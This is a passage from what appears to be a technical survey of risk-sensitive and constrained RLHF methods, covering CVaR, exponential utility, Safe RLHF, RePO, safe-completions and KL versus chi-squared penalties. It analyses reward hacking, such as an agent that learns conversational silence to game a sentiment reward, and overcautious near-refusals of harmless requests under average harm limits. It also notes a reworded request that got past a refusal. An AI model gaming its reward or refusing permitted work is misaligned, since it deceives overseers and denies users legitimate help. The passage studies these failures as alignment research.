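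The method uses the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula directly. A small network learns a threshold for each prompt and tail fraction α. Responses that score above the threshold all count equally, and responses below it lose 1/α points for each point of shortfall. The algorithm therefore uses good responses as well as bad ones. To let the model adjust to different tail fractions, Liu and colleagues add five small sets of weights to its attention layers, and another network sets the mix for each fraction. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters in their smallest model.

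They trained the model at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at values in between. The model generated 64 responses to each test prompt, and they averaged the scores of the worst responses, using fractions from 20% to 80%. The harmlessness scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the sentiment scores for Pythia-2.8B. The fixed models in the middle three rows use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

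| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% | Positive sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.70 | −2.26 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Trained at 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Trained at 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Separate model for each test | 8.63 | 9.42 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.68 | 9.44 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

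The adjustable model did about as well as separate models, each trained for one tail fraction. Describing the desired tail fraction in an untrained model's prompt worked much less well, with a harmlessness score of 1.10 on the worst 20%.

Training at 90%, which is close to ordinary RLHF, made the worst 20% of movie reviews more negative than before training, even though the broader average improved. This result is only suggestive, because the sentiment scores varied widely between training runs. On sentiment, choosing the tail fraction involves a trade-off, because the model trained at 10% did better on the worst 20% but worse on the worst 80%. On harmlessness, it did better on both. The harmlessness scores don't measure helpfulness, so they can't show whether the model became overcautious.

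Most of the scores come from the same reward models that Liu and colleagues used in training, and a model can learn to exploit those reward models. As a check, they used another language model, Gemma 4, to compare responses for safety. On the harmlessness task with their smallest model, Gemma 4 chose the separate models' responses over the adjustable model's in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

No experiment covers a tail fraction below 10%, although the paper's motivation is rare, severe harm. With 64 responses per prompt, the worst 20% is 13 responses, and the worst 1% would be less than one. Small tail fractions also magnify errors in the scores. Liu and colleagues prove that CVaR can change by up to 1/α times the average shift in the scores, where α is the tail fraction. At α = 1%, an average error of 0.01 could change CVaR by as much as 1.

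They also leave open how an operator should choose α, and warn that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less cautious. For high-stakes uses, they recommend restricting α to a tested range.

### Exponential utility

CVaR gives an outcome no weight if it is just outside the tail and full weight if it is just inside. Exponential utility gives every outcome some weight, which rises smoothly with cost. The agent minimizes

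(1/θ) · log E[e^(θC)],

where θ sets its aversion to risk. This is the certainty equivalent of an exponential penalty, and a similar formula lies behind the KL penalty.

For normal noise, it equals the average cost plus θ/2 times the variance, which is x + 0.005θ in the running example. With θ ≈ 41 and a limit of 1, the agent stops at 0.79, as does the agent with the 5% CVaR limit. But the two agents respond very differently if one run in a thousand also carries an extra cost K. The table shows the largest sure cost each agent would accept to remove that possibility.

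| Extra cost K | Average cost | CVaR at 5% | Exponential utility, θ ≈ 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.8 |

An agent with exponential utility treats a one-in-a-thousand disaster almost as if it were certain. This is the opposite of tail blindness, and the agent could give up nearly everything to avoid a remote risk. If the costs have a heavy tail, the average of the exponentiated cost is infinite, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

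*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) argues for exponential utility partly because CVaR can lead to inconsistent plans. For example, suppose an agent minimizes CVaR at 50%, and half of its trips begin with a cost of 10. On those trips, it can then accept a further cost of 2 or take an even chance of 0 or 3. Before setting out, the agent prefers the gamble because it lowers the average cost of the worst half of its trips, those that begin badly, from 12 to 11.5. Once a trip has begun badly, the agent applies CVaR only to the remaining cost. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes now has a cost of 3, so the agent prefers the certain cost of 2.

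Exponential utility avoids this reversal if costs simply add up. A cost already incurred multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how the agent's options compare. If later rewards are discounted, this property fails unless θ also changes over time. Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead keep θ fixed and apply the formula at every step. They prove that this version has a single best value for every situation, and that for a given policy it approaches the original objective as θ approaches zero.

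The exponential average is difficult to estimate from samples. In the running example with θ ≈ 41, half of the average comes from runs where the noise exceeds 4.1 standard deviations, which happens about once in 50,000 runs. A sample of 1,000 runs would usually include none of these, so the estimate would understate the risk.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues avoid computing the exponential average by training a network to predict the next situation and using its predictions to estimate future value. Their analysis shows that with perfect predictions, the estimate becomes an ordinary average with an adjustment for how unpredictable the next situation is. The estimate then omits the difference between the exponential and ordinary averages, and that difference makes exponential utility averse to risk. They bound the resulting error. They also report that in simulated control tasks the full algorithm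 was competitive with established methods and gave stable control over the balance between risk and reward.

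## Average and per-response harm limits in language model training

A developer can also score the harmfulness of a language model's answers separately from their helpfulness and limit the harm score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to RLHF. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones, so the natural limit is zero.

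Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead and enforced the limit with a multiplier. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and before the second and third they looked for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

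### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term safety compensation for a flaw in the average limit. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is harmful.

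Compensation is possible because a multiplier penalizes harm linearly. With a multiplier of λ, lowering an answer's harm score by 1 earns the model λ points even if the answer was already safe, so the model can gain by, for example, refusing harmless requests. Suppose a model gets a harmless question and a dangerous one equally often, and has two possible answers to each.

| Question | Answer | Helpfulness | Cost |
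|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Full answer | 5 | −1 |
| Harmless | Near-refusal | 2 | −10 |
| Dangerous | Instructions | 6 | 5 |
| Dangerous | Refusal | 1 | −1 |

With no limit, the model gives the full answer to harmless questions and the instructions to dangerous ones, for an average cost of 2. Switching to the near-refusal on a harmless question gives up 3 points of helpfulness to lower the cost by 9, or a third of a point of helpfulness per point of cost. Refusing a dangerous question gives up 5 points to lower the cost by 6, or 0.83 per point. The model therefore earns the most reward within the limit by giving an overcautious near-refusal to four in nine harmless questions and harmful instructions to every dangerous one.

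With a hinge penalty on each response, the near-refusal no longer gets any credit for its low harm, so the model answers the harmless question in full. On the dangerous question, giving the instructions scores 6 − 5λ and refusing scores 1, so the model refuses if the penalty weight λ is above 1.

Peng and colleagues looked for compensation by fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on groups of prompts for which its average harm score started above, near or below the limit. In the group that started below, nearly half of the answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer on that group, but training with a hinge on each response reduced the number of unsafe answers. In additional tests, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with the average limit, compared with a few with the hinge. They repeated each test five times.

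### A hinge on each response

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximizes the average of

helpfulness − λ · max(0, cost),

with the usual KL penalty. In each round, the algorithm sorts the model's answers into safe and unsafe. It uses the safe answers only to improve helpfulness, and the unsafe ones to improve helpfulness and reduce harm together. It then raises λ in proportion to the average excess cost, counting safe answers as zero. An ordinary multiplier falls when the average has slack, but this price can only rise, up to a cap that the designer sets. A very helpful harmful answer may still be worth its penalty at that cap.

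Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The cost model from Safe RLHF scored answers to one set of test prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers to about 500 prompts, most of them from other datasets. The last column gives the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original, followed by the share on which it preferred the original.

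| Model and method | Safe answers, cost model | Average cost | Change in helpfulness | Safe answers, GPT-4o | Trained or original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | 44.0% | 6.2 | – | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca, average limit | 90.6% | −12.5 | −0.71 | 51.2% | 50.8% / 8.7% |
| Alpaca, hinge | 96.1% | −13.9 | +1.01 | 72.0% | 67.6% / 8.0% |
| Llama, original | 41.6% | 7.5 | – | 22.0% | – |
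| Llama, average limit | 76.7% | −6.9 | −1.20 | 45.9% | 44.0% / 23.1% |
| Llama, hinge | 91.5% | −12.4 | +0.16 | 68.6% | 65.3% / 9.5% |

The hinge produced more safe answers on both models, by both measures. It also slightly increased helpfulness, while the average limit reduced it. We would expect this pattern if the average limit was leading the models to be overcautious on some prompts and harmful on others.

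However, the two methods differ in more than the shape of the penalty. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had published. For Llama, they trained both models but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. They also scaled down the reward in RePO, which gives harm more weight, and list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. The cost model that scored the answers in the table had also guided the training, so a trained model could have learned to exploit the cost model's errors. GPT-4o's judgments are a useful check on this, although it was instructed to prioritize harmlessness.

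The average costs are another reason for caution. Both Safe RLHF models finished with average costs far below the limit of zero, where an ordinary multiplier would keep falling and give the model more freedom to be helpful. In the Llama experiment, the settings kept the multiplier at 1 or higher, so training continued to reward lower costs even when the average was already below the limit. The hinge doesn't reward lowering costs that are already below the limit, yet training with it produced even lower average costs. The training curves for Alpaca are therefore better evidence of compensation than the final scores.

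### Stronger limits on the average

An average limit can also fail because the developer estimates the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two safeguards. During training, the average harm plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. After training, the algorithm tests the model on prompts it has set aside and calculates an upper bound on the true average harm. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The developer chooses the acceptable chance, such as 10%, of approving a model whose true average is too high.

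Under this guarantee, safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Suppose half of 4,000 test answers have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. The 90% upper confidence bound on the average cost is about −2.35, so a model that gives harmful answers half the time would pass.

The training safeguard is stricter because it adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. In this example, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With batches of 128 answers and 4,000 test answers, the paper's formula gives a multiple of about 0.5. The model would miss the training limit, because −2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 1.25, which is above zero. The multiple shrinks as the batches grow, and the model meets the limit once the multiple is below a third.

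In 30 training runs with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, every model passed the final test and none had a true average above the limit. If the failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated the high-confidence model more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It rated the model less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee depends on the prompts in use resembling those in the test, so it would not hold if users began sending new kinds of harmful requests.

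Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a hinge penalty that has a fixed weight. They apply the penalty to the average cost, as in the exact penalties of constrained reinforcement learning, so it would not penalize a pair of answers with costs of −10 and 5. They chose the average because they expected a limit on every answer to make training brittle.

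But they also replaced the cost model with one that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Scores can't fall below 0, so a very cautious answer can no longer offset much harm elsewhere. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, the average is roughly the share of harmful answers. A limit of 0.05 on the average would then allow about 5% of answers to be harmful, much like a chance constraint.

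Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and the permitted excess is 0.1, the weight must be at least 100. In practice, they used a moderate weight. When they fixed it at 30, every test answer was safe according to their cost model, but many safe and useful answers became much less helpful. The penalty's shape may explain this, because whenever the average cost is too high, the hinge penalizes the cost of every answer, including borderline answers that are safe on their own.

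In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method won 54% of the time against Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around safety training, the new method gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The new cost model scored the jailbreak answers, and this favors the new method because it used the same cost model in training.

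Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of the new penalty from that of the new cost model. The new cost model could account for much of the improvement. They scored 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model with both cost models. The old one rated only 94 as safe, while the new one rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of these. In one example, the old cost model rated as unsafe an answer that told the user to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. Training against a cost model that wrongly flags so many answers can make a model overcautious whatever the shape of the penalty.

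Developers can also apply these penalties without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have a model write several answers and pick the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times its harm score. They calibrate λ on a small set of prompts so that the average harm score meets the limit. This penalty is linear, so an answer gains from being safer even when it is already within the limit. Pandit and colleagues instead use a hinge penalty, which counts only the harm above the limit in each answer. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough penalty weight keeps the chosen answer within it or only slightly above. With ten candidates, more than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

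### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which sorts the answers of a new model and a reference model from least to most harmful and compares the two lists rank by rank. If the new model's harm score is no higher at any rank, its harm scores are stochastically smaller, which is a stronger condition than a lower average. RAD averages the improvements across ranks and requires the result to reach a target. The developer can give some ranks more weight than others, and putting all the weight on the most harmful ranks targets CVaR, which other researchers have used directly in fine-tuning.

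With equal weights, RAD can still let large improvements in some answers compensate for a lack of improvement in others. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5, while the new model's costs are −25 and 5. No rank is worse, and the average improvement is 10, which was the target in the experiments, yet half of the answers are as harmful as before. RAD also counts a rank that becomes worse as zero instead of subtracting the increase in cost, so meeting the target guarantees a matching reduction in risk only if no rank becomes worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that almost no such ranks typically remain by the end of training.

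They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting and compared it with Safe RLHF, whose limit they set to require about the same average improvement. They used a cost model to estimate the share of safe answers, and GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' answers on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Weighting of the ranks | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
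|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (average limit) | 93% | – | – |
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One rank only (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Most harmful ranks only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising with harm, power curve | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising with harm, exponential curve | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights did no better than an average limit, as the example suggests. Weights that emphasized the most harmful answers produced a higher share of safe answers. The power and exponential weightings were also about as helpful as Safe RLHF and did better on HarmBench. The CVaR weighting's lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between training runs.

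The CVaR model had the highest share of safe answers but a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF. A developer who compared only the averages would have picked Safe RLHF, which gave harmful answers more often. The CVaR model was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, so focusing on the worst answers did not remove the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

### Grading answers by severity

OpenAI changed the reward itself. It had trained earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that the wording of a request could change the result. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions for a circuit to ignite fireworks material when the request read like an engineering problem, but it refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

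Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the decision to comply. One model grades safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's policy. Another grades helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The safety score can't exceed 1, so extra caution in one answer can't offset harm in another.

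The reward h · s equals helpfulness, h, minus a penalty of h(1 − s). This penalty grows as a mild violation becomes more serious, so the model has a reason to leave out the most dangerous details. A reward that depends only on whether the answer broke the rules gives it no such reason, just as a fixed crash penalty gives a car no reason to brake before an unavoidable collision.

The penalty can never exceed the answer's helpfulness, so it is also capped. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 1 and a 30% chance of being a severe violation, and is otherwise fully safe. Its expected reward is 0.7. A safe partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 has a lower expected reward, so training favors the full answer. Making the possible violation more harmful doesn't change this, because a severe violation already has a safety score of 0. Training would favor the partial answer if its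 helpfulness score rose above 0.7, so the credit for explanations and alternatives can make a model safer as well as more helpful.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions but also differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal or dangerous activities, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Each cell lists the refusal-training result first.

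| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Rated the more helpful | Change in clearly unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% → 90% | 30% → 53% | −33% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% → 90% | 32% → 56% | −50% |

Automatic graders scored answers to about 9,000 further prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety changed little on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, although the model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illegal activities. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

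The evidence on needless refusals is indirect. The graders rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer). On harmless requests, safe-completions raised this score by a small but statistically significant amount. Either fewer needless refusals or better answers would have this effect. The score rose by more than a point on malicious requests, where the model replaced flat refusals with safety advice and alternatives.

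In both comparisons, the remaining unsafe answers were less harmful with safe-completions. Graders rated the harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, they rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, both kinds of training produced about the same share of safe answers, and safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point.

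We would expect this pattern from a penalty that grows with severity, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the penalty alone caused it. Safe-completion training also included examples of partial answers and rewarded the model for suggesting alternatives. Either change could have made its unsafe answers less detailed.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a narrower approach that doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This could make refusals more useful, but it wouldn't stop a model from refusing harmless requests.

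## KL penalties and rare extreme rewards

Most of the language model methods described so far also include a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model departs from the reference model. It measures that departure rather than harm, and developers use it because reward models make mistakes. A reward model is usually most accurate on the kinds of responses the reference model gives, so a trained model that stays close to the reference model should avoid the reward model's worst errors.

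For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y, and π(y) the trained model's. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses and log is the natural logarithm. It is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the log of the probability ratio. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely as before counts for log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, each time the model gives it. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With a reward r(y) for each response, training maximizes the average reward minus β · KL.

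### The best trained model

Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability h onto response y. The average reward rises by h·r(y), and the penalty rises by h·β·(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1). At the optimum, moving probability from one response to another can't help, so the quantity

r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

must have the same value, A, for every response. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) · e^((r(y) − A)/β). The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines A, and the result is

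π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / E₀[e^(r/β)],

where E₀ is the average over the reference model's responses. The best trained model therefore takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over β, and rescales. If β is 1, each extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. If β is 0.1, each point makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

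### A risk-seeking value

The best achievable score, average reward minus penalty, is the average of the quantity that equals A for every response. The value of the whole problem is therefore A itself:

A = β · log E₀[e^(r/β)].

This is the exponential utility formula from the discussion of CVaR, with reward in place of cost. The formula makes an agent averse to risk when applied to costs, but here it gives extra weight to the best outcomes. The Arrow-Pratt measure is −1/β at every level of reward, so the formula describes an agent that seeks risk more strongly as β shrinks. When rewards vary little, the value is roughly the average reward plus the variance divided by 2β.

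Suppose the reference model always earns a reward of 1 on one prompt, and earns 0 or 2 with equal chance on another. With β = 1, the first prompt is worth 1 and the second is worth 1.43. If the rewards are correct, the second prompt's higher value makes sense, because training can shift probability from the bad response to the good one. But a high score raises the value by the same amount whether the response is excellent or the reward model has overrated it.

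The preference for spread applies only across the responses that the reference model might give. If a single response has uncertain consequences, the objective uses its average reward, and the KL penalty makes the model neither more nor less willing to take that gamble.

### A flawed response that takes over

Suppose the reference model gives a flawed response with probability 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10. Every other response scores 0, and β is 1. The average of e^r under the reference model is 0.999 + 0.001 × 22,026, or about 23.0. The flawed response accounts for 22.0 of that, so the best trained model gives it about 96% of the time.

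The penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. A policy that always gives one response incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p), where p is the response's probability under the reference model. With β = 1 and p = 0.001, the penalty is 6.9, less than the reward of 10. Making the response a thousand times rarer adds only another 6.9. At this β, the policy gains by exploiting a mistaken reward of 10 on any response that the reference model gives more often than about once in 22,000 attempts.

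A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence is much harsher on rare responses. Half the chi-squared divergence is

½ · E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²].

The penalty for making the flawed response certain would now be about 500 instead of 6.9. At the optimum, each response's probability ratio is 1 + (its reward − the average reward)/β, as long as none of these ratios is negative. The average reward under the reference model is 0.01, so the flawed response's ratio is 1 + 9.99 = 10.99, and its probability rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

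| β | Flawed response with a KL penalty | With half the chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 10% |

Under the KL penalty, lowering β from 2 to 1 turns an occasional error into the model's usual answer, whereas under the chi-squared penalty the error becomes more common gradually. With the chi-squared penalty, the maximum of expected reward minus the penalty equals the average reward plus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, that is 0.06 here, compared with 3.14 under KL. Both penalties favor more variable rewards, but this preference grows with the square of an extreme reward under chi-squared and with its exponential under KL. The chi-squared penalty would limit a rare response just as much if its high reward were deserved.

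### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The flawed response had a fixed reward, so a large enough β would have controlled it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the reward model's errors have no practical upper limit. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and calls a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(sx), grows without bound as x increases.

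They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some other model has an average reward above any target and a KL divergence below any positive limit. The proof constructs such a model:

1. Choose a gain in reward, c, and a high threshold, t.
2. Raise the probability of the responses that score above t until they make up a share c/t of all responses. Lower the others to match.
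3. The boosted responses score at least t each, so they contribute at least c to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference model's chance of scoring above t.

With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t. Raising the threshold t therefore drives the KL divergence to zero, while the gain in reward stays at c or more. The table uses c = 10. P, the probability that the reference model scores above t, is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

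| Threshold t | Share of boosted responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model behaves like the reference model in all but one response in 100,000, and that one response accounts for the entire gain. If true quality has a light tail, no response that rare is good enough to raise the average noticeably, so average quality is no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues named this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

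Raising β doesn't solve the problem. With heavy-tailed rewards, E₀[e^(r/β)] is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, possibly along with true quality. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a fixed value. The model can then raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and offset the change in KL by exploiting less often or by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Once the reward is large, exploiting less often would reduce it a lot, while worse ordinary answers would reduce it only a little.

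### Light tails

With light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. In the light-tailed example above, the reference model's average reward is 1, and no model within 0.15 nats of it can average more than about 1.65. In the heavy-tailed example, the same 0.15 nats was enough to raise the average reward by at least 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. Suppose both are normally distributed, quality with a variance of 1 and error with a variance of 4. The optimally trained model raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. At β = 0.5, error rises by 8, which is four fifths of the apparent improvement, but quality still rises by 2.

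Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Suppose that a reward model's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are large for ordinary responses and small for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores soon stops improving quality. Earlier experiments found that a model's true quality eventually falls as training raises its reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence is the cause, because the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

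They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A model that gave this response 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain from this exploit. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and future reward models could have heavier tails.

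A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. But a capped reward, like any capped penalty, produces tail blindness, which is a problem if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its rewards were clipped.

### A reference model that only predicts

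Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns errors in the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, find a weakness in the reference model. Developers would like the trained model to stay close to the behavior of people they trust, but in practice they keep it close to a model that predicts what people would write, which is a weaker restriction.

Suppose that trusted people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a 1% chance because it has too little evidence to rule it out. The predictor is still very accurate, since the KL divergence from the people to the predictor is only 0.01. A trained model that takes the action 1% of the time matches the predictor exactly, so its KL penalty is zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never do.

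Cohen and colleagues then consider an idealized predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. This hypothesis fits all past data as well as the ordinary one does, so its relative weight depends only on how much longer its program is. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. An agent can then switch to near-optimal reward seeking after such an event with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

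More training data raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly. As the data grow, simple events that have never happened become scarcer, so describing one takes more bits. Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. They also show that total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between two distributions, would be a worse basis for a limit. Even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted people, an agent under such a limit would raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

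Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, an open model, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference model. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

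With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent used much of its KL budget at the start to establish the pattern of silence. After a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same approach with moderate success.

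OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with better teaching. It picked the untrained model over the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 89%. It picked the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82%.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always show a behavior that the reference model would show in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behavior than its budget seemed to allow. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, even though the KL per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL of a conversation rather than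 the KL per token.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the more alarming claim that near-optimal reward seeking is simple enough to keep the penalty small. Mixtral is also far from the idealized predictor in the theorem.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted people. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, any action that the people would never take has a probability of zero, so no finite KL budget permits it. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference model.

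### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the ordinary reference model and change the penalty. They argue that the chi-squared divergence measures how far a developer can trust the reward model on new responses. In the worked example, the reward model is wrong by 10 on one response in a thousand. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is only 0.32, so it would look accurate in testing. On another model's responses, its average error can be as large as 0.32 times the square root of 1 plus the full chi-squared divergence. That bound is 0.33 for the model trained with half the chi-squared divergence as its penalty and 9.6 for the one trained with KL. The reward model's actual average error on the KL-trained model's responses is also 9.6.

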